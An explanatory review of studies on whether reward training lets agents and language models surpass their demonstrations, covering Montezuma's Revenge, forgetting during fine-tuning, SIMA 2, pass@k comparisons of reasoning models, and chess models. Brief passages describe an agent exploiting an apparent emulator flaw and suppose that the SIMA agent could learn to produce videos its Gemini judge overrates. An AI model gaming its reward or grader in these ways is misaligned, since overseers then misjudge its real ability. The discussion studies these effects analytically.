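### One demonstration of Montezuma's Revenge

Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, used one recording of an Atari game in which the player crosses rooms full of traps and enemies to collect keys and treasure. To reach the key that gives the first reward, the player has to climb down a ladder, use a rope, climb down another ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. An agent that acts at random earns a reward about once in half a million steps.

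Salimans and Chen solved this problem by first starting the agent near the end of the recorded game. Once at least 20% of its attempts matched or beat the demonstrator's score on the remaining part, they moved the starting point a little earlier, and they repeated this until the agent could play from the beginning. At each stage, the agent had to learn only a short new stretch because it already knew how to play most of what followed. Dreamer 4 later gained a similar advantage by starting its imagined episodes in the middle of recorded games.

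Suppose an agent must make 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options, and earns a reward only at the end. If it starts at the beginning and guesses, it succeeds about once in a million attempts (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). If it starts one step from the end, it succeeds half the time. After learning that step, it can start two steps from the end and again has only one new choice to learn. The total number of steps needed then grows roughly with the square of the sequence's length (about 400 for 20 choices) instead of doubling with every added choice.

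The researchers recorded the demonstration themselves, using a tool that let them rewind the game and correct mistakes. It scored 71,500 points in about 15 minutes. The trained agent scored 74,500 in about 12 minutes, partly by collecting more diamonds. It also took a different route from the one in the recording, using a key that reappears after enough time has passed. Salimans and Chen describe the key's reappearance as "a feature of the game that was unknown to us". OpenAI calls it a flaw in the emulator, the program that runs the old game on a modern computer, in its notes on the code.

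Whichever description is right, the agent did not learn the trick from its demonstrator. The researchers had played and recorded the whole game themselves, and they didn't know that the key would return. Because there was only one demonstration to check, this is better evidence of novelty than a professional player's impression that AlphaStar had its own style. But the demonstrators were novices. Expert players have reported scores more than ten times as high, and some of them may have known about the key.

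The result is weaker evidence about reinforcement fine-tuning because the agent never learned to imitate the recording. Training used the recorded game as a series of starting points and as a score to match, but did not reward the agent for copying the recorded actions, so there was no imitated policy that could already have contained the trick. The experiment shows that reward can lead an agent to depart from a demonstration that guides its practice, but it does not show what would have happened if the agent had first learned to copy the demonstration.

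The agent also learned this one route much better than the game as a whole. When the researchers made the game repeat the agent's previous action with a probability of 25% at every frame, the average score fell to 10,000. The method worked much worse on two other Atari games, Gravitar and Pitfall. Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors, so the researchers could not check whether repeated runs would give the same result.

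Uber's *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* reports that Go-Explore, without using human demonstrations, outscored agents that had learned from them. Go-Explore searched for successful routes by returning to promising states it had already reached, then used Salimans and Chen's backward method to train a policy on those routes. The human player had thus mainly given the earlier agent a route through the game, which a search could also find if it could reset the game to any state.

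Dharna and colleagues conclude from many such cases that reward training does more than reproduce known play efficiently. They add that the same process produces both discoveries and exploits. The reappearing key could count as either, since the score rises whether the agent has found a clever route or a fault in the program.

### Skills lost before they are needed

Starting near the end also lets the agent practise the last part of the task from the beginning of training. Ordinary fine-tuning starts each episode at the beginning, so the agent can lose the later skills to catastrophic forgetting, which Baker and colleagues blamed for their failed run in Minecraft.

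Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, divide a task into close states, which the agent visits from the start, and far states, which it can reach only by getting through the close ones. They find that training on close states can make the agent forget what it already knew about far states, so it has to relearn those skills when it gets there.

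This can happen in two ways. The agent may have learned only the later part of a task, such as how to pick up an object but not how to open the drawer that contains it. Or it may have learned to imitate the whole task with small errors, which accumulate so that it rarely gets far enough to practise the later parts, even though it could originally handle them to some extent.

The researchers compared ordinary fine-tuning with several ways of preserving earlier skills. Rehearsal stores states from the original training and penalises the agent if its action probabilities in those states move away from the starting policy's. Kickstarting applies the same penalty in the states the agent currently visits, much as Baker and colleagues' KL penalty did in Minecraft. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to the network's most important parameters. Episodic memory keeps old experiences in the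 training data, but works only with algorithms that can learn from stored experience.

| Task | Starting policy | Ordinary fine-tuning | Best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetHack | Imitated a bot and scored over 5,000 points | Score fell and did not recover | Kickstarting, over 10,000 points |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Could play from Room 7 onwards | Lost much of its skill in Room 7 | Rehearsal |
| Four robot tasks in a row | Could do the last two | Hardly better than training from random weights | Rehearsal, all four tasks completed in 80% of attempts |

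NetHack is a game of exploration and combat in a dungeon whose layout changes every game. The starting policy learned by behavioural cloning from 115 billion steps of play by AutoAscend, a bot that follows handwritten rules. The policy rarely left the first level, although AutoAscend often went deeper. Fine-tuning with kickstarting doubled the policy's score and made its exploration more like AutoAscend's.

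The 10,000 points are a record among neural networks, but they do not show that the agent surpassed its demonstrator, AutoAscend, which Wołczyk and colleagues describe as the best-performing bot. Some of the improvement probably came from recovering skills that AutoAscend had demonstrated and the cloned policy had copied imperfectly.

The best remedy depended on which skills the agent risked losing. One branch of the NetHack dungeon contains Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Solving it brings no immediate reward but unlocks equipment useful later. Rehearsal preserved this skill because the stored games included the puzzle. Kickstarting was less effective because the agent did not reach the puzzle early in training. Kickstarting failed completely in Montezuma's Revenge and the robot tasks, where it forced the agent to copy the starting policy in situations that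 policy had never learned to handle.

In the robot task of pushing an object around a wall, Wołczyk and colleagues also measured how quickly the skill disappeared. After 100,000 steps of fine-tuning on the earlier tasks, the policy still gave high probabilities to some of the correct actions, but its success rate had fallen to zero. A little forgetting can have this effect when a task needs many correct actions. If the chance of choosing correctly falls to 95% at each of 100 steps, and one mistake means failure, the agent succeeds 0.6% of the time. When the agent later relearned the task, it found a different solution.

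When an agent trained with reward fails to surpass its demonstrators, successes may have been too rare for it to find, or it may have started with the necessary skills and lost them before it could use them. The failed Minecraft run would have looked like a limit of reward training if Baker and colleagues had not also tried a KL penalty. A developer can check for forgetting by placing the fine-tuned agent directly in a later part of the task and comparing it with the policy learned by imitation, or by repeating the training with rehearsal and seeing whether that restores progress.

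In Pushcut, Li and colleagues removed the KL penalty, partly to leave the robot freer to explore. This seems to contradict the advice above, but their cloned policy was not at risk of forgetting later parts of the task before it reached them. The can task took only about 150 steps, and the policy already completed it in more than a quarter of its tests, so it practised every part from the first update. A penalty for leaving the cloned policy would also have discouraged pushing. Wołczyk and colleagues likewise warn that preserving a poor starting policy can prevent improvement.

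Training on more demonstrations can also cause forgetting. On LIBERO, Li and colleagues trained the one-demonstration policy further on nine tasks and tested it on a tenth. Cloning 450 more demonstrations of the nine tasks often reduced success on the tenth to zero, while reward training usually improved it, in one case from 43.3% to 71.8%. Learning from the policy's own attempts may have required smaller changes to the network than copying someone else's movements. Wołczyk and colleagues did not study networks with more than a billion parameters, so their results may not apply equally to this model, which has about seven billion.

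### Self-improvement in SIMA 2

Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025), in *SIMA 2*, trained an agent to play many different games. They started with Gemini Flash-Lite, a language model that can also process images, and trained it mainly on recordings of people playing with a keyboard and mouse. They then used reinforcement learning in the same games, on tasks that a program could check. The agent succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor and came close to human players. The original Gemini model completed only 3.2% of the program-checked tasks, so nearly all of the agent's skill at controlling a game came from the two training stages. The main comparisons, with the predecessor and with people, don't show how much each stage contributed.

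The team measured what the model forgot at each stage. After imitation, its score on AIME mathematics problems was 25.5% lower than the original model's, in relative terms, even though the training data included ordinary language tasks meant to preserve such skills. After reward training, the loss shrank to 15.4%. The loss grew from 4.0% to 8.4% on programming questions and from 16.3% to 19.5% on science questions. Most of the forgetting therefore happened during imitation.

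The team tested whether the agent could improve without further demonstrations by placing it in ASKA, a Viking survival game that they had left out of its training. A Gemini model scored a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success, and the agent then trained on its own scored attempts. On a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire, its scores rose over successive rounds until they passed 50 across the whole set. On some tasks, it scored higher than human players. In the full version of the system, Gemini also generates the tasks.

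The SIMA Team describe the system as learning new skills from scratch in a new environment. The agent had no demonstrations from ASKA, but it had demonstrations from other games of people gathering resources, using menus and building things, and it could do some tasks in ASKA before it practised there. The higher scores may therefore reflect familiar skills adapted to a new setting. They may also reflect more efficient play, since Gemini gave lower scores to attempts with unnecessary actions. An average score does not show whether the agent learned to do new tasks or improved at tasks it already did clumsily.

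Another weakness of the scores is that Gemini both rewarded the agent and measured its progress. The team adjusted Gemini's instructions so that its ratings would agree with human judgements on a small set of videos, but an agent trained for many rounds can learn to produce videos that Gemini overrates. In the can task, the simulator checked where the can was, but in ASKA an independent check would require people to rate videos from before and after training without knowing which were which.

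## Reasoning models compared by repeated sampling

Li and colleagues did not count how often their robot pushed the can before reward training. Such counts are easier with language models, because a model can attempt a mathematics problem hundreds of times and a program can check every answer. Researchers give a base model and its reward-trained version the same problems and plot pass@k for both as k grows. If the base model catches up, they conclude that reward selected solutions it could already find, but if the trained model stays ahead, they take this as evidence of a new ability.

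Suppose a test contains two problems, and the base model solves each of them in 10% of its attempts. After reward training, the model solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average score with one attempt rises from 10% to 45%. If a problem counts as solved when any of seven attempts succeeds, the base model averages 52% and the trained model 50%. With 50 attempts, the base model solves both problems almost every time. Anyone who asks each question once would prefer the trained model, although it can solve only one of the two problems.

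### Where the curves cross

Yue and colleagues ran this test on models for mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They compared these with versions that another project had trained with GRPO on school and competition problems. The six benchmarks ranged from GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, to the 2024 AIME. They also included two other models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, for their strong AIME results. The researchers sampled up to 128 answers per problem on most benchmarks and up to 1,024 on the smallest.

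The trained models led with one attempt, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, one of the mathematics benchmarks, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Oat-Zero and DAPO led their base models by nearly 30 points on AIME with one attempt, but they also lost their lead as attempts increased. The programming and image models showed the same pattern, although most of them had learned from worked examples before reward training.

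The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a block of 51 programming problems, the trained model solved one that the starting model had missed and failed four that the starting model had solved. Both samples are small. If gains and losses were equally likely, all four changes on AIME would go in the same direction one time in eight.

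To see whether the choice of algorithm mattered, Yue and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model themselves with six methods, without a KL penalty. The methods differ mainly in how they decide that an answer beat expectations. PPO, for example, replaces GRPO's group average with a second network's prediction of the reward. The training set contained 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems. The researchers tested the models on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, a set of 500 easier competition problems:

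| Model | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| PPO | 26.8% | 69.2% | 75.2% | 97.2% |
| ReMax | 23.8% | 67.5% | 73.5% | 96.6% |
| RLOO | 28.1% | 69.2% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0% | 69.7% | 75.4% | 96.8% |
| DAPO | 26.5% | 67.0% | 75.6% | 96.4% |

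The large gains with one attempt almost disappear at 256 attempts, which supports the view that training mainly selects among behaviours the base model already had. But the table does not support the paper's stronger claim that base models consistently overtake their trained versions. Three of the six methods finished slightly ahead of the base model on Omni-MATH, and all six did on MATH500. Most of these leads amount to only a few problems, so the trained models are better described as matching the base model than as falling behind it.

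With every method, the trained model also solved far fewer problems in one attempt than the base model solved in 256. On Omni-MATH, the gap was more than 40 points. Even if reward training can only select among behaviours the base model already has, the selection in these runs was far from perfect.

### Whether the reasoning was already there

Solving the same problems does not show that two models solve them in the same way. Yue and colleagues therefore measured perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. For a response of T tokens, it is

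perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(yₜ)),

where P(yₜ) is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the previous ones. A perplexity of 1.2 means that the tokens had a typical probability of about 83%. The researchers took two AIME problems and drew 16 responses to each from the base model and 16 from the trained one. The base model found the trained model's responses about as predictable as the more predictable of its own. From this, Yue and colleagues infer that the base model already contained the trained model's reasoning paths.

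This is weak evidence for such a broad claim. It comes from only two problems, and perplexity averages over the whole response, so a single unlikely step barely changes it. If one token in a 1,000-token solution has a probability of one in a million, it raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%, yet the base model would almost never produce that solution. The new part of a solution may be exactly such a step.

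The researchers also read the base model's reasoning to check whether it had reached correct answers by luck. They chose problems that a model solved, but in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had 25 such problems and gave correct reasoning at least once on 24 of them. The trained model also had 25, and gave correct reasoning at least once on 23. For AIME, the researchers first removed 12 of the 30 problems because the base model could occasionally guess the answer without writing any reasoning. Among the hard problems that remained, the base model reasoned correctly at least once on five of six, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model on four of six.

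One of the two base-model solutions that the paper prints as correct shows why such reasoning is hard to judge. The problem is to find how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. After two failed tries within the same response, the model sets up a valid equation but makes two arithmetic mistakes. It adds up the owners of each item and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, and the model gives the correct answer, 73. The solution plainly uses a valid method, but a strict marker would not accept it.

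Yue and colleagues contrast reward training with distillation, in which a model learns to imitate solutions written by a stronger model. They tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. It scored well above its base model at every k, which shows that the test can detect an expansion in the problems a model can solve.

The contrast between distillation and reward training is weaker evidence about reward than it appears, because the two methods provide very different amounts of information. A correct-or-incorrect reward gives at most one bit per attempt, while a copied solution gives the student thousands of tokens to learn from. The student's results also can't show whether reward training created the reasoning in its teacher, DeepSeek-R1, or only selected it.

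### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that base models often reach the right answer through wrong or incomplete reasoning, so pass@k overstates their reasoning ability. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the reasoning written before the answer) are correct.

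They also explain why a reward for the answer alone should improve the reasoning. Let p be the probability that the model reasons correctly, α the probability that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the same probability for faulty reasoning. If α is greater than β, the average GRPO advantage is

(1 − p)(α − β)/σ for correct reasoning, and −p(α − β)/σ for faulty reasoning,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose that p is 0.1, α is 0.9 and β is 0.1. Half of all correct answers then come from faulty reasoning, and each of these earns as much reward as a properly reasoned one. But correct reasoning earns the reward nine times as often, so its average advantage is about 1.9, against −0.2 for faulty reasoning. Training will tend to make correct reasoning more common.

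The theorem assumes large groups of attempts that contain both successes and failures, so it does not cover problems on which every attempt fails. It describes selection, because training reinforces correct reasoning that the model has already sampled. The case for a new ability therefore depends on the experiment.

Wen and colleagues compared DAPO-32B with its base model, a pair that Yue and colleagues had also tested. They used a smaller language model to judge the reasoning and checked some of its judgments by hand. When the score included reasoning, the trained model scored higher than the base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Changing the scoring rule therefore reversed the conclusion about these two models.

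The evidence from programming is mixed. A solution has to pass a series of tests, so a lucky guess is nearly impossible. Base models caught up there too in Yue and colleagues' experiments, which supporters of selection can cite. But Wen and colleagues cite another reward-trained model that kept its lead at large k, most clearly on a newer set of programming problems.

The judge can also accept correct answers reached through faulty reasoning, which it was meant to filter out. If it wrongly accepts 5% of such solutions, and a model produces 100 of them, it will accept at least one more than 99% of the time. These mistakes would probably favour the base model, if it guesses more. But the judge learned from DeepSeek-R1, so it may prefer the long, explicit reasoning that reward-trained models write. Measuring either bias would require people to grade a random sample of solutions without knowing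 which model wrote them.

### Longer training

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) makes a different objection, that earlier experiments stopped too soon and trained on too narrow a range of tasks. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and on more varied problems. On some tasks, the starting model never produced a correct answer in the attempts allowed, while the trained model succeeded every time. They describe the starting model as failing no matter how many times it is sampled, but a finite number of samples can't establish that.

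Wu and colleagues found a net loss of coverage in this model, despite its large gain at colouring networks. Liu and colleagues themselves reported that pass@k fell on some tasks.

In Yue and colleagues' own runs, longer training made matters worse:

| GRPO training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
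| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between steps 150 and 450, accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on new ones. At 128 problems per step, the model had gone through the same 2,000 problems almost 29 times by step 450. It may have been memorising them, which could also explain some of the lost coverage. The table is good evidence that more training on a small set narrows the range of problems a model can solve, but it does not refute the claim that more training on a broad set would widen that range.

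Adding a weak KL penalty did not help Yue and colleagues' model either. It scored about the same with one attempt as it did without the penalty, and much worse with 128. In StarCraft and Minecraft, a KL penalty had preserved skills that the agents needed later in an episode. A mathematics problem starts from the beginning each time and takes a single response, so the penalty may have less to preserve, but this doesn't explain why the score with 128 attempts fell.

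### Agents that search for information

Mathematics benchmarks usually give the model no new information while it works. Zhai and colleagues argue that this is why base models catch up. Their metric, PASS@(k,T), limits both the number of attempts, k, and the rounds of tool use allowed in each attempt, T. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent must first look up the director and then use the name in a second search. If it is allowed only one search per attempt, it can't get the information it needs, however many attempts it makes.

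Starting from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, they trained one copy by reward and another by imitating expert searches on the same 200 questions. They then gave each model 64 attempts with up to five rounds of search:

| 100 questions of each kind | Base model solved | Imitation solved | Reward solved | Gained and lost through reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 gained, 3 lost |
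| Two separate searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 gained, 1 lost |
| Two linked searches | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 gained, 1 lost |

Zhai and colleagues present the linked searches as the case in which reward training created an ability. But questions with two independent searches showed the same numbers of gains and losses, so the results don't show that linking the searches mattered. The two kinds of question together give ten gains and two losses. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. This is modest evidence that reward training helped search agents on both kinds of question.

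The comparison with imitation is firmer. On questions that required linked searches, the reward-trained agent solved nine that the imitating agent failed, and the reverse happened on only one. Zhai and colleagues credit this to the learning signal, because both agents trained on the same questions. But the imitating agent saw one expert search per question, while the reward-trained agent attempted each question eight times in each of ten passes, or about 16,000 attempts in all. The reward-trained agent may have benefited from this practice as well as from the reward.

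The analysis of what caused the improvement also suggests selection. Reward training shifted the agent towards strategies it already used, and most of the improvement came from how it reasoned about the information it found rather than what it searched for.

Databricks, a data and AI company, similarly argues in *KARL* (Databricks AI Research, 2026) that the gains from training a larger agent go beyond sharpening. The agent, built on the open model GLM 4.5 Air, answers questions by searching collections of documents. Databricks trained it on two kinds of task, finding one item that satisfies many conditions and writing reports on biomedical research. It also improved on four kinds it had not been trained on, such as finding every item that fits a description. With ten parallel attempts combined into one answer, it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on the company's six-part benchmark.

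When a question requires a long list of answers, a trained agent can easily beat its base model with far fewer attempts. Suppose a question has 15 correct answers, close to the average in one of the KARL tests, and the base model has an 80% chance of finding each one. If these chances are independent, only 3.5% of its attempts produce a complete list, and the chance of at least one complete list in 16 attempts is 44%. If training raises the chance of finding each answer to 95%, the agent has a 71% chance of producing a complete list in just two attempts. Two attempts by the trained agent then beat 16 by the base model, although training only made the agent more reliable at finding each answer. With 200 attempts, the base model would almost certainly produce a complete list too.

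The KARL agent's training also differed from a standard RLVR run in ways that could widen its abilities. The agent wrote its own practice questions after exploring the documents, and Databricks used improved versions of it to write more. As in self-play, the problems could become harder as the agent improved. The reward for the final answer also trained the agent to summarise its earlier searches when they grew too long to keep. Comparing the finished agent with its base model can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of reward alone.

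### Problems without a success to reward

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, try to supply a training signal for problems on which every attempt fails. They sample a model up to 256 times on each training problem and sort the problems by when the first correct answer appears. They select ten problems that the model solves only after many attempts and ten that it just fails to solve, have a teacher write solutions, and train the model to imitate them. They then train the model with GRPO on a mix of hard problems and enough problems that it can sometimes solve. They repeat this cycle three times.

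The curriculum was tested on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ordinary reward training lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average, while the curriculum raised it by 9.8 points. The base models had left 538 test problems unsolved, counting each model's problems separately, and the curriculum-trained models solved 226 of these. The total unsolved fell only to 350, because the curriculum-trained models also failed 38 problems that the base models had solved.

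This result doesn't necessarily contradict Yue and colleagues, who already hold that a stronger teacher can expand a model's abilities. The curriculum introduced solutions by imitation before reward reinforced them. About sixty written solutions are very few for an improvement this large, so reward probably did much to extend them to other problems. But the experiment compares the complete method only with ordinary reward training and with no training, so it can't show how much the teacher, the order of the problems and the reward each contributed.

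The starting scores also raise doubts. One of the five models, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, solved none of the 2024 AIME problems with one attempt and only 16.7% with 256. Wen and colleagues chose the same model to judge mathematical reasoning, and a model fit to mark competition solutions should do much better. Perhaps a limit on response length cut it off, or it gave its answers in a form that the grading program didn't recognise. If so, it could already solve some of the problems counted as unsolved, and training taught it to finish in time or write the answer properly.

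### Imitation before reward

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, suggest that the narrowing comes from the supervised stage, where a model imitates worked solutions, which usually precedes reward training. They trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. From each copy, they trained one version directly with GRPO and another first on worked solutions and then with GRPO.

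On GSM8K, direct reward training raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the supervised stage came first, reward training still raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. After only 4 billion tokens of text, direct training raised pass@1 from about 2% to about 18%. Some early runs failed to improve, though, and the researchers left them out of the reported scores.

Imitation worked much better with more worked solutions per problem. With one solution per problem, imitation alone was no better than direct reward training. With about 23, and with 8 or 32 attempts allowed at each problem, it beat every version that had received reward training. A model that has seen many ways to solve a problem covers more problems than one that has practised its own solutions. This fits the coverage argument, so it is too simple to say that imitation narrows a model.

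Thirty-two attempts are too few to establish an expansion. At a success rate of 2%, a model has only a 48% chance of solving a problem at least once in 32 attempts, so the base model's curve is still rising steeply at that point. Yue and colleagues found that many curves crossed only after more attempts. The gains also depended on the starting point. On harder problems, direct reward training did less well, and adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text before reward training increased the gains far more than making the model four times as large. Copies that solved more problems with many attempts before reward training generally solved more afterwards.

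Yue and colleagues' main mathematics models are even harder to explain this way, because they also went straight from the base model to reward training, and the base models still caught up with them. The Qwen models' original training text may have contained so many worked solutions that it served as a supervised stage. Or Bansal and colleagues' small model may have been so weak that reward training had more to add. Training both kinds of model and giving each a thousand attempts could help decide between these possibilities.

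*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also reports conflicting results on imitation before reward training. The imitation harmed later training in some studies and helped in others, mainly when the base model was weak. Some reported advantages of alternatives to the usual two-stage sequence disappeared after researchers fixed bugs in the training software.

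### What a curve can hide

A fall in pass@k can mean that a model has lost a skill, or only that it uses the skill less often. Suppose training reduces the chance of solving a problem from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. With 128 attempts, the chance of at least one success drops from 72% to 12%, and most tests would count the problem as lost. With 5,000 attempts, both models would almost certainly solve it. AlphaGo's designers found the same loss of variety, as the network trained by imitation suggested better moves for the search than the one trained with rewards.

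Yue and colleagues tested this explanation by making the trained model's responses more random, until they were as varied as the base model's. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lost variety explains only part of the fall. But adding randomness at every token is a crude way to restore variety, because it can change the wording of a solution without making the model try a different method, and it adds mistakes.

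Researchers also disagree about what a rise in pass@k means. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) found that reward training raised accuracy from 58.0% to 61.3% with one attempt and from 94.5% to 96.9% with 256. The share of problems that the model failed to solve in 256 attempts fell by more than two-fifths, which Bansal and colleagues would call an expansion. Bangera and Gupta call it sharpening, because the base model could already solve nearly all the problems.

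Their main evidence for this reading is the model's internal activity. *Capsule Lens* (2026) points out that almost all research on this question compares only what models write. Bangera and Gupta instead planted mistakes in solutions and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect them from the model's internal activity. If the model had learned to recognise faulty reasoning better, the probes should have become more accurate during training. Their accuracy stayed about the same across 13 saved copies of the model and three kinds of mistake, and they scored a faulty example higher than a sound one around 80% to 84% of the time.

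Other probes could distinguish early versions of the model from late ones using the model's activity at the final answer, but hardly at all using its activity during the reasoning. This fits the idea that training changed the model's choice of answer more than its reasoning. But a model can get better at producing good solutions without getting better at recognising bad ones, so the probes can't rule out a new ability. The model also improved only slightly in this run, which left little to explain.

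Test conditions can also change the base model's measured performance. Yue and colleagues gave the base models no worked examples, to keep the comparison equal, and as a result the models often wrote badly formatted or meaningless answers. Part of the jump on MATH500 from 34.5% to about 75% may therefore have come from learning to answer in the expected form. Bansal and colleagues gave their base model eight worked examples and the trained versions none. Neither choice is wrong, but they produce different curves for the same base model.

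### Problems that nobody has solved

Nearly all of these experiments use models with at most 32 billion parameters, because larger ones cost too much to train and sample repeatedly. The strongest systems of 2026 are more capable. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was tried on Epoch AI's set of unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. If a system solves one of these correctly, it can't have copied the whole solution from a demonstrator, because no person had solved the problem.

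That settles the demonstrator standard for the solution but not how the system came to find it. Its base model might have produced the same proof once in 100,000 attempts, or it might have been able to produce every step but never combined them. Distillation from other models, a larger base model or a search through many candidate proofs could also explain the result. To attribute the proof to reward training, researchers would need to take the model from just before that training and sample it on the same problems, with the same tools and many more attempts. OpenAI has not published that model or the details of its training, so nobody outside the company can make the comparison.

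## Chess models trained on human games and then on reward

Researchers can use small models to make the comparison that outsiders can't make for GPT-6 Astra, because they can train small models many times and save them at every stage. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, using chess models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters. The models began by imitating people, as AlphaGo and AlphaStar did. They also wrote out their thinking before answering, as reasoning models do, and used no search program or self-play.

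### From human games to puzzles

The models represent each chess move as four tokens, for the piece, the square it leaves, the square it reaches and any special feature such as a check. Their vocabulary has 81 tokens and contains no words.

In the first stage, the models learned by behavioural cloning from games people played in 2022 on Lichess, a free chess website. The full collection had 54 billion tokens, and the players' ratings ran from 800 to 3000. The researchers deleted every game that passed through a position in one of their puzzles, so that no model could have memorised the answers.

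The second stage taught the models to reason by writing out possible lines of play before choosing a move. To make the training examples, a model that had already imitated human games sampled eight first moves for each of 33,000 puzzles, and several ways the game might continue after each move. A program joined these lines into a single trace, and a chess engine such as Stockfish picked the best line as the answer. In one example, a trained model writes out more than a dozen short lines, several beginning with a knight retreat, before choosing a queen move that gives checkmate.

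Only the third stage used reward, training the model with GRPO on 62,300 puzzles. The model played its moves, and the program supplied the opponent's replies. A solution earned 1 if every move matched the single best line and 0 otherwise. In each training step, the model attempted each of 256 puzzles eight times, so a run of 2,000 steps included about 4.1 million attempts, not far below DeepSeek's 5.3 million.

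### One attempt and sixteen

Reward training raised pass@1 substantially in every run, and it kept rising as training went on. Pass@16 improved for the models with 20 million parameters, quickly at first and then slowly, but it stayed nearly flat for the larger models and sometimes fell a little. Shen and colleagues note that this agrees with the results of Yue and colleagues on mathematics.

More human games did raise pass@16. The download page for the starting policies, pavelslab-nyu's *Chess-SFT-Models*, lists their scores after the second stage and before any reward:

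| Parameters | Tokens of human games | 1 attempt | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 0.53 billion | 3.0% | 21.4% |
| 20 million | 53 billion | 10.6% | 49.8% |
| 50 million | 4.6 billion | 18.4% | 60.9% |
| 680 million | 0.32 billion | 7.8% | 35.5% |
| 680 million | 48 billion | 43.4% | 81.4% |

The model in the third row had a success rate of 18.4%. If every puzzle had been equally hard for it, that rate would have given it a 96% chance of solving each one within 16 attempts. It solved only 60.9%, so it must have succeeded often on some puzzles and hardly ever on others. Nearly two-fifths of the puzzles were still unsolved after 16 attempts, so pass@16 would have risen substantially if reward training had made many of them solvable.

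In chess, most of the trained models' advantage had gone by 16 attempts, whereas Yue and colleagues' base models needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up with the trained versions. This makes the case for selection stronger. Repetition is also less likely to have caused the narrowing in chess than in Yue and colleagues' longest run, because a chess run of 2,000 steps went through its puzzles about eight times, while their run went through its 2,000 problems almost 29 times.

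Reward training's gains in pass@1 may partly recover accuracy lost in the second stage, where models that learned to write a trace had a lower pass@1 than models that learned to answer without one. Shen and colleagues chose to use traces because the traces gave the larger models a higher pass@16. They also report that they had failed to apply an intended adjustment for long sequences. Correcting this error improved the policies from which reward training started, especially the small ones.

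### What imitation predicts

Because the researchers trained many versions of the model, they could examine how the quality of imitation affects later performance. They measured imitation loss, which is low when a model gives high probability to the moves people made in games it has not seen. They then compared this loss with pass@1 after reward training, using 36 runs and puzzles of intermediate difficulty.

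The rank correlation between the two, ignoring its sign, was 0.93 at the smallest amount of reward training considered and 0.99 at the largest. A value of 1 would mean that the models' ranking as imitators exactly matched their later ranking as solvers. The 0.99 is partly a projection, because it comes from fitting a line to each run and reading it off at 10²⁰ computer operations. By the paper's formula for compute, even the longest run of a 20-million-parameter model could have used at most about a tenth of that.

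The lines have the form

R(C) = R₀ + B · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀),

where C is the computing spent on reward training, R₀ is the score at a reference amount C₀, and B is the gain from each tenfold increase in C. Models that had seen more human games had a larger B. In the fitted formula, ten times as many tokens of games added between 1.6 and 1.9 percentage points to B, depending on which model size the researchers left out of the fit. Making the model ten times larger added less.

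The gains are faster partly because a better starting policy wastes fewer rollouts on groups in which every attempt fails, as in the robot task of picking up two bottles. For the smallest models in these runs, the advantage remained when learning slowed down, though it may not last forever. Shen and colleagues estimated the score at which each of ten 20-million-parameter models would stop improving. The estimates ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher for the better imitators.

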